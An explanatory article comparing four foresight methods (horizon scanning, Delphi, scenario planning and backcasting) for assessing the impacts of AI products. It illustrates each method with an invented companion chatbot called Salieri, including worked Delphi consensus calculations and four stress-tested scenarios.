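# Foresight methods for AI impact assessment: backcasting, scenario planning, Delphi and horizon scanning compared

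## What AI impact assessment asks and where foresight comes in

AI impact assessment is the systematic identification of an AI system's possible benefits and risks, and of measures against the risks. Companies that build chatbots and hospitals that buy diagnostic tools can both carry out such an assessment. Many of the effects assessors want to know about have not happened yet, so some assessors have turned to foresight, a field about 75 years old whose practitioners explore several possible futures in a structured way to inform present decisions. The four methods they usually consider are horizon scanning, Delphi, scenario planning and backcasting, which differ considerably in what they deliver and how much work they take.

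*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) defines an assessment by three outputs: benefits, risks and mitigations, which are measures that make a risk less likely or less harmful. Most templates have a similar outline. Microsoft's, for instance, has sections for system information, risks, mitigations and a summary of impacts, according to *Impact Assessment Card* (2025). Many instruments are questionnaires, and *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, notes that such an assessment counts as complete once every question has an answer. A team can therefore complete one without identifying any effects beyond those it would have thought of anyway.

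Salieri, an invented product that Govers and colleagues gave their workshop teams to assess, shows what foresight methods are for. It is a chatbot companion that offers users company and emotional support, much as the real product Replika does. The teams played its developers. One benefit might be that a lonely person has something to talk to at night. The researchers wanted risks that a developer could act on. "Mental health" was too vague, but "sycophantic relationships with the companion" was specific enough, because a developer could respond by, say, adding some friction or a prompt to reflect. Some of Salieri's effects, such as bad advice to a user in distress, would appear in the first week, but others, such as a change in what teenagers expect of their friends, would take years and might never show up in testing.

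The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO, 2025) gives guidance on AI impact assessment to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, whatever its size. It covers the whole life of a system, from design through release to users to monitoring on the market, with updates as needed. Assessment involves both the people who build a system and the people responsible for its compliance with the rules. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) involved 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts in designing a report template. The paper also reports that developer teams often have trouble getting an assessment started. This counts against any method that needs long preparation.

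The evidence available for an impact assessment depends on when it is done. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) separates assessments made before deployment from retrospective ones. Retrospective assessors can use monitoring data, collections of reported incidents, and interviews with people who have watched the effects unfold, though causes are still hard to establish because the evidence is observational and the processes are long and complex. Before release, no such evidence exists about the system being assessed, and foresight methods are mostly an attempt to assess its impacts sensibly without that evidence.

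### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, an early contributor to science and technology studies, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a harmful effect, somebody has to know that it is coming and still be able to change the technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other technologies have come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary of the early stage, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

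His example, retold by Croy (1996) in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Now these effects are plain, but cars and their use are hard to change. Generative AI seems to be following the same course. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that many of its risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, suggest that the dilemma may be nowhere more apparent than in AI. They pair it with the "pacing problem", in which technology keeps changing during the years it takes to pass laws.

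The dilemma applies equally to a single product. Before launch, Salieri's developers could make it less eager to please with modest effort. Once a few hundred thousand people have grown attached to it, the same change does some harm of its own by taking away a companion they rely on.

Collingridge thought that people decide about new technologies under ignorance, unable to anticipate the possible outcomes, let alone attach probabilities to them. He advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes come to light quickly and are simple to undo, over relying on better prediction. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that he gave several equivalent ways to do this, including keeping options open and managing entrenchment, and they draw from him a sceptical view of anticipation. On that view, a foresight exercise looks like misdirected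 effort.

Croy objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money. A developer has to pay for monitoring and for the capacity to change course, and cannot spend the whole budget on either. Deciding how much to spend, and which mistakes to guard against, requires some idea of what might go wrong. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew cars would cause any. Croy adds that the degree of ignorance varies between new technologies. The electric car was also new in 1990, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

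For a product like Salieri, Croy's argument is stronger. Companion chatbots already exist, and incidents including romance fraud have been reported. A team that wants to catch emotional dependence early must anticipate it, or the team will not collect the data needed to detect it. Collingridge's scepticism still bears on how a team should use the results. A list of possible harms is a decent guide to what to monitor and what to keep changeable, but it gives little reason to assume that nothing else will happen.

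### Forecasting, foresight and kinds of future

Forecasting estimates what will happen, or how probable it is, while foresight explores several futures to inform a decision now. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) relates this difference to the system under study. When we understand the system's components and how they interact, we can often predict one likely outcome. When several distinct outcomes remain open, foresight practitioners gather information on each, work out the implications and discuss which would be desirable. The UK Government Office for Science gives a more practical reason to go beyond forecasts, which is that those based on past trends assume the world will stay broadly the same.

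A forecaster working on Salieri might ask how many adults will use a companion chatbot every week in 2030. A foresight team might ask what happens if most teenagers have one, or if the company goes bankrupt and shuts its chatbot down. The team's questions can't be answered with a single number, but a good forecast would help the team decide which one to spend time on.

In practice the boundary is unclear. *Foresight* (Cuhls, Dönitz and colleagues, 2024), a history of the field by researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer ISI and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reports that the two words competed for years and that people in many regions still use them interchangeably. Hines (2025), in *Methodologies in Futures Studies and Foresight*, writes that arguments over the field's name start up every few years, often when someone new arrives, and then fade without a conclusion.

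A more useful distinction is among the four classes of futures that Henchey proposed in 1977. Possible futures include anything that could happen, plausible ones make sense given what we know, probable ones are likely on current trends, and preferable ones are those that somebody wants. Practitioners often draw the classes as a cone that opens out from the present, because the range of possibilities widens further into the future. In *The Futures Cone, use and history* (2017), Voros recounts that he began using an early version in 2000 as a foresight analyst at Swinburne University.

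Evidence bears on whether a future is possible or probable, but whether it is preferable depends on whose preferences count. Salieri's investors and the parents of its younger users may agree about what is likely and still want different things. Some studies therefore assess likelihood and desirability separately. Ojanen and colleagues asked experts to rate statements about European AI policy, such as one predicting new citizen panels, once for likelihood and once for desirability.

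The four methods help answer different questions. Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may become important, used to find out what is coming. In a Delphi study, researchers survey experts in several anonymous rounds and share the panel's answers between rounds to find out what the experts judge. In scenario planning, a team asks "what if?" by writing several contrasting, plausible futures and testing decisions against each. Backcasting starts with a desirable future and works backward to find out how to get there.

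The Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* groups the methods similarly, with horizon scanning and Delphi under "What is changing?" and scenarios under "So what for our futures?" For Salieri's developers, a scan might turn up the first reports of fraud through companion bots, while a Delphi panel could estimate how common dependence will become. Scenarios would let them test a launch plan in a world where regulators treat companions as medical devices. Backcasting would suit a developer who already has a goal, such as a companion that leaves its users with more human friends than they had before.

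### From RAND to government foresight units

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed scenarios, Delphi surveys and simulation models during the 1950s, largely to support the military. Cuhls and colleagues describe the early futurologists as people who assumed that human development followed a line and tried to predict where it led. In the 1960s many researchers thought they could simulate the whole world, though their first models could handle only a few variables. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome, used simulations to explore different futures, and Cuhls and colleagues count it among the earliest scenario studies in policy.

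In the 1970s much of this work was called technology assessment, the study of what a particular technology would do to the economy, society and policy. Its purpose was close to that of AI impact assessment today, and its practitioners ran into problems that AI teams also face. By 1975 one practitioner, Jochem, had concluded that a neutral assessment was impossible, partly because assessors know only some of the causal relationships and partly because poorly organised groups tend to be left out. He recommended involving the people affected.

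After Sackman harshly criticised Delphi in 1975, most countries that had tried it stopped using it. Japan kept using it and has run a national survey on science and technology every five years since 1970. At the start of the 1990s Germany adopted the Japanese model, followed by the UK, France and South Korea, and national foresight programmes spread from there. This led to standing units and programmes. The UK's Government Office for Science now publishes a toolkit of 12 methods for civil servants, Germany has added horizon scanning to its national programme, and the European Commission issues regular foresight reports.

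Backcasting became a standard foresight method late. Hines compared the three method collections that have in turn been the field's reference works, published in 1978, 1997 and 2009. All three include Delphi and scenarios, and the later two include scanning. None includes backcasting, though other lists have since 2008. Most of these methods were developed for questions about countries and whole sectors, and an AI development team with one product and a release date is a newer kind of user.

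### What to compare the methods on

All of these exercises call for divergent thinking, which produces many ideas, and convergent thinking, which groups them, judges them and chooses among them. Govers and colleagues adapt Alex Osborn's three stages of brainstorming (ideation, convergence and decision) to impact assessment, so that a team generates impacts, sorts them into groups, and then works out mitigations. The order matters because if Salieri's developers start judging after ten minutes, they will work out mitigations only for the first few risks anyone mentioned. Collecting signals in a horizon scan is divergent work, whereas a Delphi run for consensus is mostly convergent.

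Six criteria are useful for comparing the methods, and three of them come from the list that Govers and colleagues used to screen foresight methods for AI. Future orientation is how far a method is designed to identify later consequences as well as present ones. Breadth means that the method works across many contexts and was not built for a narrow one, such as managing a supply chain. Fit to a single product means that the method can be applied to an AI application, since some methods only make sense for a process or an organisation.

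A method is practical if a team can apply it to its own system with the time, money and skills it has. A small company can't use an impractical method, even one that does well on future orientation. The remaining criteria are accuracy, meaning whether events matched what the exercise anticipated, and effect on decisions, meaning whether anyone acted differently because of the exercise. Effect on decisions is the hardest to observe because it requires knowing what the team would have done otherwise.

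Accuracy needs more care than the others because it applies only where an exercise makes a claim that events can contradict. Delphi exercises often make such claims. The big national surveys asked experts when a given development would come about, so their answers can be checked against what happens. Cuhls and colleagues note that critics called the method predictive for this reason. A Policy Delphi is meant to map disagreement over policy options, so it has no single right answer to score.

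Scenario planning should be judged by whether the set of scenarios left out something important that happened. A team that writes four contrasting futures knows that at least three will not happen, so those that don't should not count as errors. That test doesn't work for backcasting, which starts from a future somebody wants. If that future never arrives, the plan may have been bad, or nobody may have followed it. Horizon scanning falls between Delphi and scenario planning in how easily its results can be checked. Reviewers can later see which signals led to significant developments and which developments the scan missed, but a signal usually comes without a date or a probability, and a scan with no false alarms probably left out too many uncertain signals.

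Forecasts are harder to check when people act on them. Suppose Salieri's developers foresee widespread dependence, limit session length, and dependence stays rare. A simple score would count the warning as wrong, even if the limit prevented the dependence. Pérez-Ortiz warns that a published forecast may also help bring about the outcome it describes by swaying decision-makers or markets. Anyone checking an old exercise therefore needs a record of both what people expected and what they did in response.

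## How horizon scanning and Delphi work

Horizon scanning and Delphi both gather knowledge scattered across many people and condense it into a form a team can use. A scan starts from evidence such as news reports, patents and forum posts, whereas a Delphi study starts from a panel's judgement on questions that data can't yet answer. Researchers often combine the two. The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) includes a review of 48 journal articles on foresight, in which Delphi and its variants were the most common way to run a scan.

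### Open-ended and issue-centred scans

Scanners look for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous signs of a possible change. Amanatidou, Butter and colleagues (2012), in *On concepts and methods in horizon scanning*, distinguish these from wild cards, which are sudden, unlikely events with a large impact. An issue emerges when several weak signals combine. For example, a forum post by a man who wants to name his chatbot as next of kin would be a weak signal. If a hospital then reported a similar request and a law firm began advertising advice on the subject, a scanner could reasonably write it up as an issue.

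In what Amanatidou and colleagues call an exploratory scan, the scanners have no particular issue in mind. They set a loose search profile for their field, collect whatever looks new, and group the signals only once they have plenty. An issue-centred scan starts with a document that sets out a fairly complete story about how some development could lead to a large impact. The scanners work out what else should be happening if the story is right, then search for signs that it is or isn't. Amanatidou and colleagues compare exploratory scanning to generating hypotheses and issue-centred scanning to testing one.

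Salieri's developers could run an open-ended scan by looking for changes in how people use companion chatbots. For an issue-centred scan, they might start with an article's claim that teenagers who confide in chatbots stop confiding in friends. If the claim is right, school counsellors should be hearing about it, and surveys of teenage friendship should start to shift. The team would also record evidence against the claim, such as a survey that found no change.

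Issue-centred scanning can reveal new information about a known threat, such as a route by which a disease could spread. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, describe a web system that the Australian government has used since 2006 to watch for animal and plant diseases. Software collects news, research and social media posts by keyword, and registered users promote the items that matter. The system picked up a report of oyster herpes virus on a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. It then emerged that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment to other countries. The Australian government responded by decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

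### Running a scan

The team first writes a question and decides how far ahead, and where in the world, to look. Finding the right breadth can take a trial run. Scanners at the US Forest Service began with "natural resources and the environment", found in pilot scanning that this was too broad, and narrowed it to forests. A question can also be too narrow. In *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) gives the example of a project on the future of the car, which would probably miss wider changes in how people get about. Salieri's team might ask, "Over the next five years, what could change the effect of a companion chatbot on its users and the people close to them?" This includes parents and partners, who may never open the app.

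Next the team recruits scanners and agrees on sources. GO-Science suggests starting with no more than ten people from varied backgrounds and having them look beyond the usual sources, in trade journals, blogs, the foreign-language press and other organisations' published scans. In *Horizon scanning for European wild pollinators*, 18 experts also canvassed their colleagues. Salieri's ten scanners might be six staff and four outsiders: a school counsellor, a fraud investigator, a carer for older people, and a moderator of a forum for Replika users.

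Each scanner then writes short notes in a common format. In GO-Science's version, scanners write a page a week explaining what a development is, how it bears on the question and why they think it is important, so ten people produce 60 pages in six weeks. In the annual conservation scans that Wintle and colleagues describe, participants search independently over several months and send in summaries of their two to five best candidates. Asking the public to write is less reliable. When Amanatidou and colleagues set up a wiki for emerging issues, most contributors sent links because they didn't want to write articles about things others had already described.

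The organisers now merge duplicates, drop off-topic issues, and bring the rest to a similar breadth, because breadth affects the scores. According to *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, a very broad issue typically outscores a specific one because it includes a set of smaller issues. "AI companions and mental health" would probably outscore "users grieve when an update changes the companion's personality", though a developer can do far more about the second.

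Participants score the remaining issues in private, usually for novelty, plausibility and impact, and many scans combine these into one score. In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, 20 participants scored 81 issues from 1 to 1,000. A score of 1 could mean that the issue was already well known, or that it was obscure and unlikely to matter. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025) used a scale of 0 to 1,000 for 62 issues about military uses of AI to enhance human performance.

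Some people score generously and others harshly, so both teams adjusted the numbers before averaging them. The conservation team turned each person's scores into ranks. Hereth and colleagues used z-scores, which express each score relative to that person's own habits:

z = (score − the person's mean score) / the person's standard deviation

If a generous scorer with a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 100 gives an issue 800, the z-score is 1. A score of 400 for the same issue from a harsh scorer with a mean of 300 and the same standard deviation also has a z-score of 1.

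Scoring issues for novelty can exclude known risks that an impact assessment needs to cover. Wintle and colleagues report that participants tend to favour well-known issues, and they suggest asking everyone whether they have heard of each one, so that the organisers can keep familiar topics off the shortlist. That makes sense for a journal article about emerging threats, but Salieri's team has to deal with sycophancy whether or not it is new. The team should add familiar issues directly to the assessment's list of risks and use the rest of the scan to look for risks the list lacks.

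Before the group meets, the organisers assign people to investigate issues that somebody else proposed. In the conservation scans, each participant takes about five, usually outside their own specialty, in the hope that they will bring fewer preconceptions. Hereth and colleagues assigned at least two "cynics" to research each shortlisted issue in depth. The group then discusses each issue, and everyone scores it again in private. In the conservation scans, participants discuss the issues without knowing who proposed them. Hereth and colleagues followed the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". They sought consensus only on technical terms, to keep group pressure from distorting individual judgements.

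The final list tends to contain 10% to 30% of the initial issues. The conservation scans list 15 a year, and Hereth and colleagues published 12 of their 62. The list also has to be short enough to read, since a busy policymaker may manage only 15 to 20 half-page summaries. For an organisation's internal report, GO-Science suggests about four to eight drivers of change, including some unlikely but high-impact ones. If Salieri's team had 30 issues after merging, it might keep six and note what would show that each is growing.

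Publication can take far longer than a product team can wait. Hereth and colleagues held their workshop in June 2022, and the article appeared in December 2025. They had sorted their issues by when each would matter most, and by publication three and a half years of the first five-year period had passed. A company can circulate its own list the same week it holds its workshop.

A horizon scanning report should also describe the search. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies*, checked 17 reports from the UK's national horizon scanning centre for health care, where they work. Only 38% set out the search strategy, and 46% explained how the scanners selected signals. Without a description of the search, readers can't tell whether a topic is missing because the scanners found nothing or because they never looked.

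Horizon scanning identifies issues without deciding how to respond to them. *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* (Cuhls, 2020) places it at the start of foresight work, separate from debate and strategy building. Somebody still has to work out the consequences of Salieri's six issues and choose mitigations.

### What scanners miss

People who scan by hand bring their biases, and the results of a software scan depend on who chose the keywords. Wintle and colleagues point out that choosing the right keywords requires some idea of what you are looking for, which is a problem when the aim is to find something new. Human scanners can catch an issue that has no established name yet, an advantage that *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* also lists. Language models ease the keyword problem because they can search by meaning, but they can't search what nobody has written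 down, or text behind a paywall or on a company's internal network. A man who is ashamed of how many hours he spends with Salieri is unlikely to post about it. The developers' chat logs might show the pattern, but searching them raises a privacy question that the same assessment should cover.

The make-up of the group matters as much as the search. Of the 33 participants in the military AI scan, 26 came from the humanities and social sciences. A product team has the opposite bias and is likely to fill its list with technology. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* acknowledges that its issues reflect the people who took part, most of them from developed economies, with too few from industry, affected communities and policymaking. To find such gaps, GO-Science suggests counting the notes in each of six categories (political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental) while the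 scan is still running. The count reveals only gaps that match a category, and few organisers have gone back to see what their scans missed.

### A Delphi study, step by step

A Delphi study replaces a meeting with a series of questionnaires. The organisers first choose a question and a panel. GO-Science recommends 12 to 16 people from different sectors, and counts anyone whose experience is valuable to the question as an expert. For Salieri, the question might be how serious a risk emotional dependence will be three years after launch. That panel should include clinical psychologists, gambling researchers, designers of games that people find hard to stop playing, and a few long-standing users of companion apps.

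The first questionnaire may ask panel members what they think will matter, or ask them to rate statements that the organisers have written. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the ratings and the reasons for them. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge adds in its guide to the technique that extreme outliers must justify their position. The experts can then revise their answers, and the cycle repeats.

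Much of Delphi's value comes from the reasons panelists give for their ratings. Suppose a gambling researcher rates dependence at 5 because, in her field, a small group of heavy users brings in most of the money. A psychologist rates it at 2 because he assumes that Salieri earns the same from every subscriber. He then reads her comment, finds that the app also sells extra message credits, and raises his rating. He would have had no good reason to change it if he had seen only that the panel's median was 4.

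In GO-Science's version of Delphi, experts suggest about ten ideas each in round one, pick their top ten from the combined list in round two, and rate roughly the top 40% in round three. They rate each issue only once, so nobody revises a rating after seeing the other experts' ratings. This produces a decent list of priorities, and GO-Science allows three to six months for it. A team that wants to know whether its experts' views survive criticism needs at least one more round.

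Organisers should decide in advance when to stop a Delphi survey. Under the protocol in *SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions for early phase dose-finding clinical trials*, a committee ends the survey once the ratings show both consensus and stability, meaning that the panel agrees and has stopped changing its answers. The survey has two planned rounds, with a third if it seems likely to yield more information. A panel that splits evenly in rounds two and three is stable but has not reached consensus. Further rounds would mainly wear people down, so the organisers should report the split.

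Delphi uses anonymity and controlled feedback to prevent particular problems that arise in meetings. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who ran a three-round Delphi for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, name conformity and status effects, where people go along with the majority or with the most senior person. If nobody knows who wrote what, a junior researcher can contradict a professor, and the professor can back down without embarrassment. Passing feedback through the organisers also keeps a talkative person from taking up most of the time. Saeri and colleagues expect it to reduce artificial disagreement as well, where two experts differ only because they read a definition differently.

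Delphi panellists are usually anonymous to one another but not to the organisers. Ojanen and colleagues, for example, did not reveal respondents' identities to one another, but needed to know who had answered twice.

### Classical, policy and real-time Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer were among the RAND researchers who developed classical Delphi. In their best-known early experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. That question has a numerical answer, even if nobody knows it. The experts answered in repeated rounds, which were meant to bring their estimates closer together and, the developers hoped, closer to the truth.

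Murray Turoff proposed the Policy Delphi in 1970 for questions that have no such answer. Its organisers recruit a deliberately mixed panel and try to draw out the options, the arguments for each and the assumptions behind them. This changes the procedure. Ojanen and colleagues sent back only the general findings of the first round and let new experts join in the second, which would spoil a classical study because newcomers have no earlier answer to revise. Salieri's team would want a classical Delphi to estimate how common dependence will be, and a Policy Delphi to find out whether the app should cap the length of a conversation.

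Harold Linstone and Turoff edited the field's standard handbook, *The Delphi Method* (1975), which also describes a real-time form. A computer compiles the answers instead of the organisers, so there are no separate rounds. Participants enter a rating, see the group's current result and the comments, and can change their answer until the study closes. This could shorten a study from months to weeks, which would suit a product team. Its weakness is that the first few people to answer determine what everyone after them sees, whereas in a study with rounds every expert gives a first opinion before seeing anyone else's.

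CSER describes a further departure from standard Delphi, the IDEA protocol, which Hereth and colleagues used for their scan. Participants argue directly in a workshop, then give their final estimates privately. This makes the exchange of reasons quicker and fuller but removes some of the protection that anonymity provides.

### When a panel counts as agreeing

A Delphi study that reports consensus needs a numerical threshold for deciding that its panel agrees. There is no standard threshold, and *An Instrument to Measure Maturity of Integrated Care* reports that published ones range from 55% to 100%. Careful organisers set theirs before the first ratings arrive so that they can't pick whichever threshold gives the result they prefer.

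Suppose ten experts rate the risk of emotional dependence on Salieri from 1 (negligible) to 5 (severe). In round one they give 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 5. In a later round, after feedback, they give 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth ratings, is 4 both times.

Two rules from recent Delphi studies on AI can be applied to these numbers. Saeri and colleagues require at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it, which is called the median rule here. Under what is called the neighbour rule here, Ojanen and colleagues take the two neighbouring scale points that together hold the largest share of ratings. They call consensus low if that share is at least 60%, medium from 70% and high from 80%, and find no consensus below 60%.

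| | Round one | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4 | 4 |
| Within one point of the median | 8 of 10 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Exactly on the median | 3 of 10 (30%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Median rule | Fails | Passes |
| Fullest pair of neighbouring ratings | 4 and 5 (60%) | 3 and 4, or 4 and 5 (80%) |
| Neighbour rule | Low consensus | High consensus |

Round one fails both parts of the median rule but narrowly shows some consensus under the neighbour rule. The later round satisfies both rules, but it would not satisfy every published rule. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* requires at least 85% of the panel to choose one of the top two ratings, and a statement that gets between 70% and 85% goes to another round. In the later round, 80% chose one of the top two ratings, so under this rule the panel would have to vote again.

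The median rule and the neighbour rule can also produce opposite results from the same answers. If five experts say 4 and five say 5, every rating falls in one neighbouring pair, which is high consensus under the neighbour rule. But the median is 4.5, which nobody chose, so the median rule fails. In a panel of ten, each person accounts for ten percentage points. If the expert who gave a 3 in the later round had given a 2, the share within one point of the median would have dropped to 80%, and that one answer would have made the median rule fail.

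Some studies therefore add a measure of spread. *Expert consensus on barriers, facilitators and digital strategies to improve mental health* required at least 70% of its ten experts to agree with a statement, and an interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the ratings) of no more than one point. For a panel that scores a whole list of issues, Wintle and colleagues suggest Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement on the order to 1 for identical rankings. It can reveal disagreement that average scores hide. For Salieri's developers, the full row of ten ratings is more useful than any of these results and takes less space than explaining the rule.

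### How agreement can mislead

The choice of panel can determine much of a Delphi study's result. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that their study may have shown more faith in formal regulation because only 2 of the 22 experts in its first round came from industry. Adding rounds doesn't correct for this, because feedback can only circulate views that panel members already hold. If Salieri's panel consists of psychologists who treat addiction, it may well agree quickly that dependence is severe, while a panel of satisfied users may agree just as quickly that it is rare.

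Experts also drop out. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 experts, of whom 22 answered the first questionnaire and 12 of those answered the second. In *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals*, the panel went from 16 members to 11 and then 12, so the number of votes needed for a 70% majority fell from 12 to 8 before rising to 9. Dropout is most dangerous when the people who leave are the ones who disagree. If the two of the ten experts who rated Salieri 1 and 2 in round one got tired of defending themselves and quit, six of the remaining eight ratings would be 4 or 5. That is 75%, so the neighbour rule would give medium consensus instead of low, although nobody had changed their mind. Organisers can catch this by comparing the first-round answers of those who stayed with those of the people who left.

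Anonymity weakens the pressure to conform but doesn't remove it. The experts don't know who disagrees with them, but they do see where the group stands. Requiring outliers to justify themselves adds to the pressure, since an expert who is short of time can avoid the extra writing by moving towards the median. In the worked example, the panel's central judgement of the risk never changed, but the spread narrowed, with three experts giving a 5 at the start and only one at the end. Those who changed their scores may have learned something or may have given in to the pressure. Critics cited in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* warn that Delphi can lend unjustified confidence to subjective judgements, even though experiments have generally found its estimates better than those of ordinary meetings.

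CSER recommends secretly asking a few participants to argue against the emerging consensus. A simpler check is to ask everyone who changes a rating to give a reason. If the expert who went from 5 to 4 cites the counsellor's account of how teenagers actually use the app, the change reflects something the panel learned. If the reason is "happy to go with the group", the organisers should report the original 5 as well.

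## How scenario planning and backcasting work

A Delphi panel can tell Salieri's developers how serious a risk experts think emotional dependence will be. Scenario planning helps the developers choose a launch plan that can hold up if the world around the app changes, and backcasting helps once they know which future they want.

In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) found more than two dozen definitions of "scenario" and 23 techniques for producing one. They use "scenario development" for creating the futures and "scenario planning" for the whole project, including the scanning beforehand and the decisions afterwards. A team that confuses the two may write good scenarios but never use them to test its decisions.

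### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user needs to know. Predictive scenarios answer "What will happen?", exploratory scenarios answer "What can happen?", and normative scenarios answer "How can a specific target be reached?"

Each category has two types. A predictive scenario can be a forecast, such as Salieri's number of users in 2030, or a what-if, such as the effect on Salieri if a phone maker gives away a rival next year. An exploratory scenario is external if it describes developments its user can't influence, such as new regulation, and strategic if it follows the possible results of the user's own choices, such as Salieri's team dropping a paid feature.

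Normative scenarios are preserving if adjusting the present system is enough to reach the target, and transforming if the system itself has to change. Salieri's developers could probably halve the number of complaints by improving moderation. Making a companion that leaves its users with more human friends is harder, because the app earns more the longer people talk to it. Backcasting is mainly for targets that require changing the system. The four futures below are external scenarios.

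### Building four futures

The usual scenario planning technique takes two uncertainties, considers two outcomes for each, and combines them into four futures. Pierre Wack developed it at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s, and Peter Schwartz's book *The Art of the Long View* (1991) popularized it. According to Bishop and colleagues, it became so dominant that most practitioners don't know there are others.

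The team starts from the decision, since that determines which uncertainties matter. Before launch in 2027, Salieri's developers have to settle how the app will make money and what limits it will have. They look ahead to 2032. GO-Science recommends looking at least five years ahead, and usually 10 to 20, but the design they launch will be long gone by 2047.

Next, six or more people spend about two hours listing drivers of change. Each driver should have a direction, so "more people living alone" is better than "demographics". The group places every driver on a grid by how important it is and how certain its outcome is. It acts now on important drivers with certain outcomes and includes them in all four futures. Important drivers with uncertain outcomes are the critical uncertainties. Of the unimportant drivers, the group tracks the uncertain ones and sets aside the rest. The grid records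 what the participants believe, so a driver can look certain only because nobody in the room doubts it. Including outsiders helps the group notice such assumptions.

GO-Science suggests collecting at least ten critical uncertainties and writing each as a line between two extreme outcomes. The two chosen as axes should be independent of each other. Suppose Salieri's team first tries "strict or light regulation" and "common or rare dependence". If dependence became common, regulators would probably step in, so a future with common dependence and light regulation would be unlikely to last, and the team would have only three useful futures.

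It then tries a social uncertainty and a technical one. The social one is whether people will talk to companions alongside their friends or instead of them. The technical one is whether companies will run companions on their own servers or users will run them on their own devices with free, downloadable models. These are not perfectly independent either, because a companion that no company can switch off may make it easier to withdraw from people. Still, all four combinations are easy to imagine.

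| | Alongside friends | Instead of friends |
|---|---|---|
| On companies' servers | The Café | The Hotel |
| On users' own devices | The Shed | The Cabin |

GO-Science advises teams to give the futures names with a common theme, and not to save the pleasant name for the future they prefer. The team then describes daily life in each future.

In the Café scenario, a woman rehearses a difficult phone call with Salieri on the bus and then makes the call. Users switch apps whenever they find a cheaper one. Dependence is rare, and the main worry is privacy, because a handful of companies hold millions of intimate conversations.

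In the Hotel scenario, a 20-year-old has talked to Salieri, an AI companion, for four hours a day since he left school. When the price goes up, he has nobody but Salieri to complain to. A rival company goes bankrupt and its users lose their companions overnight. Regulators can at least find the companies responsible and order them to change.

In the Shed, people download a free model, give it a personality and swap tips with friends who have done the same. Few of them will pay Salieri for conversation. Children use companions that have no age check, though mostly to show them off to each other.

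In the Cabin scenario, people who have stopped seeing their friends run AI companions that no company can monitor or limit. A Futures Wheel, a diagram that traces the first-, second- and third-order consequences of one change, helps to add detail to a scenario like this. The team writes the change in the centre and finishes each ring before starting the next. The first ring might include "no company holds the chat logs". In the second, nobody can therefore count the heavy users or offer them help inside the app. In the third, school counsellors learn about the problem from absences, months after it began.

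### Testing options and choosing signposts

The team now tests its options against each future, a step known as stress-testing or wind-tunnelling. In GO-Science's version, a separate group takes each scenario and judges whether every option is robust, needs modifying or is redundant. The groups may not change the scenario to rescue an option. Salieri's results might look like this:

| Option | Café | Hotel | Shed | Cabin |
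|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell extra message credits | Robust | Modify | Redundant | Redundant |
| Cap the length of a session | Redundant | Robust | Redundant | Modify |
| Train the companion to encourage contact with friends | Robust | Robust | Modify | Modify |
| Let users take away a copy of their companion | Robust | Robust | Robust | Modify |

Message credits work in the Café, where people buy a few. In the Hotel, most of the money would come from the users least able to stop, so the team would need a spending limit. Conversation is free on a user's own device, so nobody buys credits there. A copy of the companion protects Hotel users if the company fails. In the Cabin, it could leave an isolated person where nobody can see how he is doing, so the team might add a check-in that he can choose to keep.

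A session cap, which many people would propose as the first measure against dependence, works unchanged in only one future. Few Café users would reach the cap, and Cabin users would switch to a companion without one. The developers should therefore prepare the cap as a contingency plan and start on the last two options now. GO-Science calls a single workshop of this kind "a rough and ready process" and warns that people get defensive about options they already favour, so someone who didn't design the session cap should lead the discussion of it.

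A contingency plan needs signposts, which are observations that would show which future is approaching. Salieri's team could track the share of conversation time that comes from the heaviest 5% of users. It could also ask people who cancel whether they have moved to a companion that runs on their own device. Each signpost should have a threshold and an action, so that the team doesn't keep putting off a decision. For example, the plan could say "introduce the cap if the heaviest 5% account for more than half of conversation time for two quarters in a row".

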